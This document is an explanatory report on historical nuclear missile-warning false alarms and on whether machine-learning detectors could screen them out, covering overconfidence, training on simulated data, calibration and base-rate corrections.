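Actual warning systems have given far more false alarms than the detector in the illustration. Hart and Goldwater published official counts of the conference calls that follow a possible warning. In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 routine missile display conferences, the lowest level, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine ones and 69 for possible threats. Over those 18 months, four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, the second level. No alarm had ever reached the third level, which brings in the president.

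None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, so officers evaluated a false threat every three or four days. Threat assessment conferences happened about once every 137 days. With the base rate from the illustration and a system that would catch 99% of attacks, the probability that such a conference was a response to a real attack would have been roughly 1 in 7,400.

The period was not unusually bad. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, recorded in *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) that a computer mistake in a radar system led to a threat assessment conference in June 1978, the third that year. In 1985, congressional auditors at the GAO found that NORAD had addressed the problems behind earlier false reports, but that false events "have not stopped".

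Sensors and computers both contributed to the four conferences of 1979 and 1980. In October 1979, a West Coast radar indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes listening to the call and wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted moment of impact passed. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The March 1980 conference concerned a real Soviet launch of missiles for troop training. Their projected landing area briefly included Alaska and part of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the conference ended after five minutes, when officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

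The other two conferences followed faults in computers and communications. NORAD estimated that such faults produced false information only two or three times a year. They were a tiny share of all false indications but caused two of the four most serious alarms. Four cases prove little, but the pattern makes sense because a sensor error usually adds one strange object, while an error introduced after the data have been combined can look like a whole attack.

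### Five false alarms

The alarms of 1960 and 1983 most resemble hallucinations. In both, a sensor recorded something real, but the software produced a conclusion that the data did not support.

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon rising over Norway. Its computer classified them as several missiles and raised the alarm to level 5, meant to indicate a 99.9% likelihood of attack. *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013) quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's account of what exposed the error. The display at NORAD lacked the impact areas and time to impact that real missiles should have produced. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and NORAD's deputy commander thought an attack very unlikely while he was there. In Bayesian terms, the commander lowered the base rate for that day. He also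 knew that the radar had been operating for only four days.

The Soviet engineers who designed the satellite system that raised the 1983 alarm had taken precautions against reflected sunlight. Geoffrey Forden of MIT explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the satellites looked at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. At that angle, sunlight reflected from clouds also had to pass through more atmosphere, which should have weakened it. On 26 September, however, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so as to maximise the reflection from high clouds. This may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating the year before.

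*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says that the system reported the launches with the "highest" confidence, sounded a siren and flashed a red screen. Petrov, the duty officer, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. His reasoning about the number of missiles fits Bayes' rule well. His superiors had told him to expect a massive strike, so a report of only five missiles was much more likely if the new system had gone wrong than if the Americans were attacking, which made the small number evidence of a fault. But this protection depended on luck. Forden points out that the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the sunlight had produced hundreds of reported launches. When Petrov made his decision, he had no second type of sensor to check the satellite's report against.

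The American alarm of 9 November 1979 is the clearest example of a common-cause error. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion to say, as Forden and other popular accounts do, that someone loaded a training tape into the live computer. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

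The simulation put the same convincing attack on screens at several command posts. In a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how officers recognised that the attack was false. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers noticed the contradictions within a minute and declared the attack false in under six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft still took off.

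A faulty 46-cent chip caused a false missile warning on 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the line, with zeros for the number of attacking missiles. The chip was in the computer that prepared the message, and it changed some of the zeros to twos. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers.

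Officers at the command posts saw that the sensors had detected nothing, that the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and that different posts were seeing different attacks. This too was a common-cause error, since one chip corrupted several displays, but it was easier to recognise than the 1979 error because the displays disagreed. Even so, the alarm probably came very close to reaching the president. National security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski later said that an aide woke him at 3 a.m. with a report of a Soviet attack, and that he was a minute from calling Carter when the aide told him other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the aide's call to November 1979. Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980, which fits better because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m., while the November one, according to Forden, began shortly before 9.

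The government concluded that the system had worked because people caught the errors. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that a false alarm could have had much worse results if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests, according to the National Security Archive. A satellite would have detected real missiles while the computer displayed false ones, and officers might have taken the agreement as confirmation. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet training launches that led to the March conference came only 11 weeks before the chip failed. Hart and Goldwater raised the opposite danger, that crews might fail to recognise a real attack if false data preceded it.

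The 1995 alarm arose because people misjudged the purpose of a real rocket, not because of a hallucination or a common-cause error. On 25 January, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews tracked it correctly, but its path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile meant to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase, for the first time by his own account. The rocket was flying away from Russia, and Forden infers that Russian satellites must have shown no launches from the American missile fields. He considers the warning system to have worked perfectly.

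### Would AI have screened them out?

Supporters of AI can plausibly argue that some of these five errors came from old, fairly crude systems and that a modern model would have rejected them.

The 1983 alarm is the best candidate for a false alarm that AI could have prevented. Sunlight reflecting off clouds is a recurring effect, the sun's position is predictable, and a model trained on many such reflections could learn how they differ from exhaust plumes. But the Soviet system was about a year old and may never have recorded that alignment before. If so, a model trained on its records would have had no example, and engineers would have had to think of the effect themselves and simulate it. The problem would have been worse in 1960, when the radar had only four days of data. Once engineers knew the moon was the cause, they could exclude it without AI because its position and distance are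 known exactly.

AI would probably not have stopped the 1979 alarm by inspecting the tracks. The simulation was designed to look like a Soviet attack, and a model that classified it by appearance might well have given it a high score. A program that compared the display with the raw sensor data would have caught the error, but an ordinary written rule could make that comparison, and officers made it in about a minute.

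A filter on satellite or radar tracks would not have prevented the 1980 false alarms, because the fault lay further along, in the messages to other command posts. Programmers installed a software fix after the alarm on 3 June, but the same fault caused false warnings again on 6 June. NORAD then dealt with it by adding standard error-checking codes and a display of what it was transmitting. The faulty chip sat between the sensors and the people who read the results, roughly where a fusion model or an automatic report writer would sit today.

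Track classification could have made the 1995 alarm worse, because a model trained on the flight paths of submarine missiles might have confirmed the resemblance that worried the Russians. The launch notice that the scientists' side had issued in advance was the useful information. Software could have matched it to the track if the notice had reached the system and the operators had trusted it.

A learned filter might have prevented one or two of the five famous cases, and probably only after engineers already understood the cause. But these cases are a harsh test, because they are the ones that got past the existing safeguards. AI can help more with the routine alarms that led to the thousands of display conferences. After the June alarms, Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause "a real alarm to be ignored", and a filter that removed many of them would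 help prevent that.

Crews could place only limited trust in the alarms that remained after filtering, because most would still be false. If a filter removed 80% of the false alarms in the illustration and missed no attacks, the chance that a single sensor's alarm was real would rise from 1% to about 5%.

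## Training a detector when there are no real attacks to learn from

Nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to train a detector on substitutes, such as missile tests and simulations, and hope that a real attack would look similar enough. When a signal is unlike anything in the training data, the most common designs still give an answer, sometimes with near-total confidence.

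### How a reading becomes a class and a score

A hypothetical detector sorts infrared tracks into three classes: missile, fire and sunlit cloud. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the speed of the hot spot and its brightness in each frame. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and repeats the process through several layers until it has one raw score for each class. Engineers train it on recorded tracks whose class they know, using a program that adjusts the weights so that the right class scores higher.

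A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into percentages:

confidence in a class = e^(raw score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

The percentages always add up to 100, so the detector divides all 100 points among the classes it knows. Suppose a large meteor burns up in the atmosphere. It is hot, bright and fast, and it belongs to none of the three classes. If its raw scores are 2 for missile, 1 for fire and 0 for cloud, the detector reports a missile with 67% confidence. That figure means only that the track looks more like a missile than like a fire or a cloud, but an officer would probably read it as a two-in-three chance of a missile.

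A fourth class for "anything else" is only a partial fix, because the network has to learn that class from examples too, and a meteor may not resemble the examples the engineers picked.

The mix of training examples also affects the score. Engineers often use equal numbers from each class so that the network learns to recognize the rare ones. If half the training tracks are real, the network's percentages apply where half of all tracks are real, but the Space Force reports about 1,200 false tracks for each real one. A score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 with the training mix. At the reported ratio, the odds fall to 99 to 1,200, a probability of about 8%. Engineers can make this correction if they know the true ratio, but the ratio would change in a war.

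### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, eventually become more confident as their inputs become stranger. Each unit in a ReLU network turns negative numbers into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. The network therefore divides the possible inputs into a large but finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score changes in a straight line as the input changes.

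As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a piece that it never leaves, because there are finitely many pieces. In that piece, one class's raw score almost always rises faster than the others, so its lead keeps growing. Softmax depends on the size of that lead, so confidence in the class approaches 100%. In the meteor example, tripling the raw scores to 6, 3 and 0 would raise the confidence from 67% to 95%, although the meteor would look no more like a missile.

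Confidence scores above about 99% carry very little information. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that above this level, an input ten times as far from the boundary between classes gets practically the same score.

More training data does not necessarily help. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), small ReLU networks learned the curve y = x² from points between −3 and 3. Extra points in that range improved the fit there, but outside it the networks extended their outermost straight pieces. A line continuing from x = 3 with the curve's slope at that point would give 51 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100, and nothing in the output would indicate the error. Similarly, more recordings of peacetime launches could make a detector very good at recognizing peacetime launches without much improving its performance on anything else.

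Hein and colleagues also tested the effect on images, using a network trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kinds, 80% on photographs of house numbers and about 83% on random noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar images, but too little to screen them out. A threshold that accepted 95% of the animal and vehicle photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

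The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, but every real sensor has a maximum reading. To check whether this mattered, Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the normal range. Confidence stayed above 95% for nearly all the images.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that designers can prevent the effect by adding a specially built extra class that wins whenever an input is far enough from the training data. Researchers are still working on the broader problem of overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, and *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) compares eight training methods for reducing it. The public doesn't know which networks missile-warning software uses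 or whether its designers have taken such precautions.

For missile warning, a harmless signal that resembles a missile is probably more dangerous than one that resembles nothing. A network reduces each track to a limited set of features, and two very different events can have nearly the same features. According to *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that this overlap is a bigger problem than excessive confidence on inputs far from the training data. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 was a similar error, though in much simpler software, which mistook sunlit cloud for a launch.

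### Images with details nobody recorded

A classifier hallucinates by attaching the wrong label to a real signal. Models that sharpen or reconstruct images can instead add an object that isn't there, before anyone labels the picture.

They can do this because a sensor loses information. If x is the scene and A is the sensor's effect on it, the recorded data are y = Ax plus noise. Two scenes that differ only in details the sensor cannot capture produce the same y. A model that reconstructs x fills in those details based on the images it was trained on. The result usually looks sharp and plausible whether or not the details are right.

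Magnetic resonance imaging offers a well-documented example. A machine can finish a scan in a quarter or an eighth of the time by taking that fraction of the measurements and having a network reconstruct the rest. Research teams competed to do this in 2020, and radiologists compared the leading entries with images from full scans. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley and colleagues, 2021) shows a brain image in which a network had drawn a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. Another reconstruction contained a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. The entries had been chosen for the radiologists' review because they scored well on an automatic measure of similarity to the full scan, and these errors had not lowered their scores enough to exclude them.

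Missile tracking has a similar problem when several objects fly so close together that a sensor records them as a single blur, a case the Defense Innovation Unit's request covers. A model trained to separate such blurs could show three warheads where there was one. A classifier given the sharpened image might then report three warheads with high confidence, and its report would correctly describe that image. There is no public evidence that American missile warning uses such reconstruction. If it did, crews would also need the original data, because nobody can compare a missile in flight with a full scan.

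### What can stand in for an attack

Dumbacher lists missile tests, space-tracking records and synthetic data as sources of training data. Engineers can make the synthetic data with either a physics simulation or a generative model. They can also use recordings of space launches.

Missile tests are the best of these because the engines are real, and satellites have recorded such tests for decades. But a new type of missile may have flown only a handful of times before a country deploys it. Governments also normally test one missile or a few at a time, from familiar ranges, and often after warning ships and aircraft to keep clear. A large attack could involve hundreds of missiles at once. Their hot spots might overlap in the satellite's view, and software that links hot spots into tracks could confuse one missile with another. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have provided recordings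 of salvos, though mostly of shorter-range weapons.

Space rockets go up several times a week, and public announcements make the recordings easy to label. The rockets burn for longer than missiles, steer into orbit and usually accelerate more slowly. They also launch from a few well-known sites, so a network could learn the shortcut that heat near a spaceport means a rocket. That shortcut would not help it identify a missile launched from a submarine in the middle of the Atlantic.

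A physics simulation can supply examples that the recordings lack. Engineers calculate how the exhaust radiates, how much of that radiation the air absorbs and what the sensor would register. They can simulate 300 missiles at once or an engine that has never flown. However, the simulation contains only the effects that the engineers thought to include. The Soviet designers, for instance, did not foresee the alignment that caused the 1983 alarm. Such an omission affects every simulated example, so producing more examples does not correct it.

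Generative models learn from recorded launches and produce variations on them, such as the same plume over snow or open sea. Training on these variations can teach a detector to ignore the background. It cannot teach the detector about missiles that aren't in the recordings, and the models may produce plumes that no engine could make. If engineers also test the detector on generated data, it may score well only because the test data has the same mistakes as the training data.

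All four substitutes represent wartime conditions poorly. Burning refineries, decoy flares and conventional missile fire could fill the sensors' view when warning mattered most. China carried out the last atmospheric nuclear test in 1980, so no satellite now in service has recorded how such an explosion affects its images. Engineers can imitate a damaged sensor by deleting pixels or adding noise, but a laser or a nuclear blast may damage it differently.

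### Gamma-ray detectors trained on simulations

The closest public test of simulated training data comes from radiation detection. A gamma spectrum is a chart of how many gamma rays a detector counted at each energy, and each radioactive isotope produces peaks at characteristic energies. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) trained neural networks on about a million simulated spectra for each of two types of handheld detector. They tested them on real measurements of the same 32 isotopes, some behind steel, lead or plastic.

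On the first detector, which uses a lanthanum bromide crystal, five network designs correctly identified 74% to 80% of the real spectra. Networks trained on labelled real spectra scored 100%. The task was easy, with one source at a time and a strong signal, so nearly all the shortfall came from differences between simulation and reality.

Two of the errors show how this happened. One network identified potassium-40, a common natural isotope, only 17% of the time. It relied on an X-ray peak produced by the detector and confused it with a similar peak from europium-152. In another case, the network misidentified plutonium-239, the main material in many nuclear weapons, as antimony-124. It relied on a peak that probably came from traces of contamination or background radiation. The simulations had not included the contaminants, so the network had never learned to ignore them.

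For a tenth of the spectra, the same network design also rated a wrong isotope hundreds of thousands of times more likely than the right one. Its confidence scores were still somewhat useful, because wrong answers generally came with more uncertainty than correct ones. But across all the spectra, confidence and accuracy differed by about 22 percentage points on average.

Lalor and colleagues then used a technique called domain adaptation. They gave the networks real spectra without saying which isotopes were in them, and trained the networks to minimise

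error on labelled simulated spectra + λ × difference between simulated and real features

The second term penalises a network if its internal features reveal whether a spectrum is simulated or real, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This pushes the network towards features that the simulation reproduces accurately. Accuracy for the design described above rose from 75% to 90%, recognition of potassium-40 from 17% to 83%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to about 4 percentage points.

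A few labelled recordings helped even more. In an earlier study with the same real measurements, *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification*, Lalor, Adams and Hagen (2024) took a network trained on simulations and trained it further on 64 labelled real spectra, an average of two for each isotope. Its accuracy reached 96%, compared with 80% for a network trained only on those 64 spectra.

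Adaptation helped less on harder problems. The 2026 study also tested mixtures of up to 14 isotopes, using one simulation program for training and a more detailed one as a stand-in for reality. The best adaptation method raised the same design's score from 0.65 to 0.69, where 1 means a perfect estimate of the mixture. Training on labelled data from the more detailed program gave a score of about 0.90.

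The simulation-trained networks misidentified about a quarter of the real spectra, even though each isotope emits gamma rays at fixed energies. A missile's exhaust plume should be harder to simulate because it varies with fuel, altitude and weather. But engineers working on missile warning have real launches to learn from, and the study with 64 spectra suggests that even a few recordings of a missile type could help a great deal.

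The main limitation is that the real spectra used for adaptation contained all 32 isotopes. Lalor and colleagues leave the case where some are missing to future work, and an attack would be missing from any real data on missile launches. Physicists face a similar problem when they search for something so rare that their measurements may not contain it. *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks* (2026) describes a search for cosmic gamma rays among far more numerous particle showers from protons. The team expected few gamma rays, if any, so it adapted its network using only real measurements and simulated protons. The network's outputs on simulated and real data differed significantly before adaptation and agreed more closely afterwards. That improved confidence in how the network treats background, but the real data could not show how it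 would treat a genuine gamma ray. Similarly, adapting a missile detector to real clouds and fires could not show how it would treat a real attack.

### Seismic detectors in unfamiliar places

Seismology provides a test of how well a detector works outside the region where it was trained. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to classify about 200,000 recordings from the US Pacific Northwest as earthquakes, explosions, surface events (such as landslides or avalanches) or noise. The best networks used spectrograms, which show how much energy a signal has at each frequency over time. These networks were more than 92% accurate on data from both inside and outside the region.

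That is much better than the first gamma-ray result, because the networks learned from real recordings, and landslides in Alaska and Washington State shake the ground in similar ways.

The errors varied with distance, however. When tested on a worldwide catalogue of 245 surface events confirmed by other means, such as eyewitness accounts or satellite images, the networks often mistook events recorded at longer distances for explosions. They also took some nearby explosions for surface events. Most of the surface events in the training data came from stations close to the source, while the explosions tended to be further away, so the networks may partly have learned to recognise distance. The networks had to assign each landslide to one of four classes, and labelling one an explosion is the type of false alarm a treaty monitor would worry about.

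Kharita and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding 1,866 recordings from the worldwide catalogue and 2,502 of nearby explosions to the training data. This is the normal way to improve a detector, but someone has to find the errors first. A missile-warning team can find and correct peacetime mistakes this way, but it would have only one chance to find mistakes in detecting an attack. The "explosions" in the study were mostly quarry blasts, so the 92% is weak evidence of how well the networks would recognise a nuclear test.

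### NET-VISA and the test-ban network

NET-VISA, which the organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses in Vienna, has the longest public record of any learning system in nuclear monitoring. It takes all the detections from a worldwide network of stations and works out which set of events would best explain them, rather than labelling signals one at a time.

The stations are far apart, and many events reach only a few of them. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) explains that automatic software can therefore combine unrelated detections from distant stations into a single event that never happened. This is a form of hallucination in which the software wrongly connects real signals. Analysts often recognise these events because a station that should have picked up the signal recorded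 nothing. Missile warning software could make the same type of error by linking separate hot spots into the track of one object.

NET-VISA uses Bayes' rule to decide whether an event is real. It starts with a possible event and divides the probability of the stations' detections if the event happened by the probability of those detections if they were noise or echoes. The calculation includes the chance that each station would miss the event, so the ratio falls when a station that was expected to detect it doesn't. NET-VISA then adjusts the event's time, place and size to raise the ratio, and discards the event if the ratio stays below one. It learns most of these probabilities from events that analysts have reviewed.

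NET-VISA also needs an estimate of how often events occur in each place, which it takes from past earthquakes. That estimate alone would have made it likely to overlook a nuclear test in a quiet area, so its designers gave every location on Earth some probability of an event, including places with no recorded earthquakes. Another approach compares new signals with a library of old ones. According to *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), its adoption has been limited because nuclear monitoring must detect events in places where none have occurred before, and this approach cannot. Missile-warning engineers would need a similar safeguard to detect launches from places with no previous launches.

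In tests, NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than the older program, Global Association. Analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018 to find events that the older program missed. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues) compares three periods of 1,200 days and reports about 4.6% more events in the analysts' bulletin after its introduction, or seven a day. The gain in daily use was smaller than in tests because analysts had already been finding many of the events that Global Association missed. The comparison is between different years, but the paper reports that earthquake activity fell slightly over the period, which should have reduced the count.

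Evidence on false events is weaker. Ali and colleagues report that NET-VISA's automatic list contains slightly more events than the older program's, but a longer list can contain more real events, more false ones or both. It is hard to tell which because analysts usually begin with the older program's output. Bondár, Arora and Le Bras say in *NET-VISA* that the resulting bulletin is biased towards that program, so they checked NET-VISA against an American earthquake catalogue instead. If the bulletin were the reference, a real event that only NET-VISA found could count as false. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association* found NET-VISA generally superior on a sparse global network, although it missed some events that the older program detected.

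Missile warning can probably learn most from the monitoring organisation's caution. The organisation ran NET-VISA alongside the existing software for years, and analysts reviewed the results over hours or days. A warning crew could also run a new detector in parallel, and probably should, but would have only a minute or two to review each track. Seismologists also have thousands of real earthquakes for testing how well NET-VISA finds events.

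### Detecting a launch and recognising an attack

Supporters of AI in early warning can fairly argue that training data do exist, because satellites have recorded a great many launches. A rocket engine burns hot for a few minutes while climbing quickly, and very little else in nature or industry does this. Once software has a good track, it can calculate the flight path from the laws of motion without any training data.

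The reply is convincing on whether a detector can recognise a typical launch. It is less convincing on hallucinations, which depend on how well the training data cover everything that is not a launch. An unfamiliar reflection fooled the Soviet system in 1983, and more recordings of missiles would not have prevented that. The Space Force also has plenty of examples of false events, since nearly all the potential events it tracks are false. Those examples should make a modern detector good at rejecting ordinary clouds and fires. But a large war would produce other kinds of clutter, and a filter trained in peacetime could mistake that clutter for missiles or discard a real missile partly hidden by it.

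Deciding whether a launch is an attack is a separate problem, as the Russian alarm of 1995 showed. A single missile rising from a known test range may look much the same whether it carries instruments or a warhead. Whether it is an attack depends on where it is going, how many others are in the air and what the government that fired it intends. A network has no examples of a nuclear missile attack from which to learn how these factors combine.

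People have no real attacks to learn from either, as Breaking Defense noted in its report of the debate between Scharre and Mineiro. Officers train on simulated attacks, and their expectations may be wrong too. But a person can reason about causes that never appeared in training, as Petrov did in 1983. A network trained on simulated attacks would learn whatever the scenario writers believed about how wars begin. If it then gave a 90% chance of attack, that number would depend on their beliefs, and there has been no real attack to check it against.

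## Can a detector's stated confidence be trusted?

Engineers can judge a detector's confidence scores only by comparing many of them with what the tracks turned out to be. A simple correction usually makes the scores fairly accurate on data like those used in training, but it often fails when the data change. Converting a score into the probability of an attack also requires the base rate of attacks, which no correction can supply.

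### Measuring the gap between scores and results

A detector is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p, the share of outputs with that score that turn out to be right is also p. Few outputs have exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bands, such as 80% to 100%, and compare each band's average score with the share that were right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, summarised the gaps with a measure called expected calibration error (ECE):

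ECE = sum over all bands of (outputs in the band ÷ all outputs) × gap between average score and share that were right

The table shows this applied to 10,000 invented tracks. Each score is the detector's estimated probability that a track is a missile, so the share that were right is the share of tracks that were missiles.

| Score band | Tracks | Average score | Share that were missiles | Gap in points | Contribution to ECE |
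|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 9,800 | 2% | 1% | 1 | 0.98 |
| 20–80% | 150 | 50% | 40% | 10 | 0.15 |
| 80–100% | 50 | 96% | 60% | 36 | 0.18 |

The ECE is 1.3 percentage points, well below the 4 to 10 points that Guo and colleagues typically found in uncorrected networks. But 20 of the 50 tracks that the detector rated as almost certain were not missiles. Tracks in that band are the most likely to lead to a conference call, but they barely affect the average because they make up only one track in 200. For high-risk uses, researchers can also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, which is 36 points here.

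The choice of bands also affects these measures. Merging the two upper bands would reduce the largest gap from 36 points to about 17 without any change to the detector. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that ECE with fixed bands can be substantially biased. The 60% figure for a band of 50 tracks is also only a rough estimate, because chance alone could easily move it by ten points.

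A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model that always returns the overall rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The Space Force reports about 1,200 false tracks for each real one, so a detector that scored every track at 0.08% would have almost no calibration error but could not distinguish missiles from false tracks.

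Researchers therefore often report the Brier score as well, which is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the outcome (1 for a missile, 0 for anything else). It improves when a detector separates missiles from other tracks, but it is a weak check on rare events. If a detector scores a real missile at 0.1% instead of 1%, it has rated the missile ten times less likely, but the penalty for that track rises only from 0.98 to 0.998. A buyer would learn more from separate results for the top band and for real missiles.

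Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Guo and colleagues found that the way they are trained is a likely reason. Training rewards a network for giving the right class a higher score, even after it classifies nearly every training example correctly. From then on, it can improve mainly by becoming more confident. In one experiment, the share of misclassified test images fell from 29% to 27% during part of training, while the network's probabilities got worse. A vendor can therefore make a detector more accurate while making its confidence scores less trustworthy.

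### What 99% means when attacks are rare

A detector's calibration holds only for the mix of cases on which engineers measured it. Suppose they calibrate a detector perfectly on data in which half the cases are attacks. In those data, 99 of every 100 cases that it scores at 0.99 are attacks. If real attacks make up one case in a million, the probability that a case with the same score is an attack is about one in 10,000.

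The correction is a form of Bayes' rule:

corrected score = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the original score, a is the true rate of attacks divided by their rate in the training data, and b is the same ratio for everything else. In the example, a is 0.000001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.000002 and b is almost exactly 2. The top of the fraction is 0.00000198 and the bottom is about 0.02, which gives 0.000099. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's score by its new rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

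| True rate of attacks | What a score of 99% is worth |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the training data) | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

Astronomers have used the same correction to look for quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies, which are very rare among the objects that a survey telescope records. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008) describes a classifier whose raw scores were based on far too high a share of quasars. The astronomers adjusted the scores to reflect a more realistic share, but admitted that this share was an imperfect substitute for the rate the formula requires. They could at least get a count of quasars from other surveys.

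The historical record barely constrains the rate of nuclear attacks. About 24,000 days have passed without a nuclear missile attack since the first intercontinental missiles entered service in 1959. That is consistent with a rate of one attack per million days, but also with one per 10,000 days, which would have left about a 9% chance of no attack so far. If each case is a day, as in the earlier illustration, the same detector score implies a 0.01% chance of attack at the lower rate and a 1% chance at the higher. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) explains that a wrong estimate of the rate biases the corrected probabilities. Statisticians can sometimes estimate a new rate from unlabelled incoming data, but if the data contain no attacks, the estimate mainly reflects the detector's false alarms.

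The formula also assumes that each class looks the same in use as it did in training. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example in which a disease becomes more or less common but its signs stay the same. A war would probably change how often missiles appear and what the sky around them looks like.

The original score would also have to be extremely precise. At a base rate of one in a million, the formula reduces a score of 99.9999% to 50%, and a score of 99.999999% to 99%. A softmax network barely distinguishes between inputs at that level, so even an officer who knew the true base rate could not use the formula to turn a raw score into a confident warning.

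### Temperature scaling, ensembles and Bayesian networks

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for overconfidence. It divides all the network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before softmax turns them into percentages. To choose the temperature, engineers set aside labelled examples that the network did not train on, called a calibration set. A program tries different temperatures and keeps the one that makes the true labels in that set most probable.

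A temperature above 1 pulls the percentages closer together. The meteor in the previous section had raw scores of 2 for missile, 1 for fire and 0 for cloud, so the detector classified it as a missile with 67% confidence. A temperature of 2 halves the raw scores and lowers that confidence to 51%. Changing the temperature never changes the top class, so the detector's accuracy stays the same.

This single number works surprisingly well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues used it to cut a large network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on a test with 100 kinds of image. It still works on newer networks. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a drop from 4.2% to 1.1% for a widely used network on a test with ten kinds of image.

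Guo and colleagues assume that the training data, the calibration set and the data in use all come from the same distribution. Temperature scaling cannot detect when this assumption fails, because it applies the same temperature to a routine test launch as to an unfamiliar event such as a meteor.

An ensemble can, to some extent, report lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then average their percentages. The networks usually agree on familiar inputs because they were all trained to fit similar examples, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones. If five networks put the probability that an unfamiliar track is a missile at 99%, 98%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the average is 53%, even though two of them were nearly certain. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit.

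The method relies on the networks making different mistakes, but networks trained on the same recordings can make the same ones. If none of the recordings shows a particular reflection from high cloud, all five networks may classify it as a missile, with an average confidence as high as any single network's. Common-cause errors like this also make two sensors less independent than they look.

A Bayesian network is meant to represent the same doubt within one model. It learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. To classify a track, a program draws one set of weights from those ranges and records the answer. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The full calculation is impractical for large networks, so engineers use approximations. One common approximation, called dropout, switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run.

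These approximations assume that the spread of answers reflects what the network has not learned. Ovadia and colleagues found that one approximation held up better than any other method they tested on distorted images of handwritten digits, but they had difficulty getting it to work on larger networks and harder images.

### Recognising unfamiliar tracks and referring them to people

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the training data. It generally uses the network's internal features, the numbers in its middle layers, rather than the final percentages. A program measures how far a new track's features lie from those of the nearest training examples, or from the centre of each class. If the distance exceeds a limit engineers set using ordinary tracks, the program flags the track as unfamiliar.

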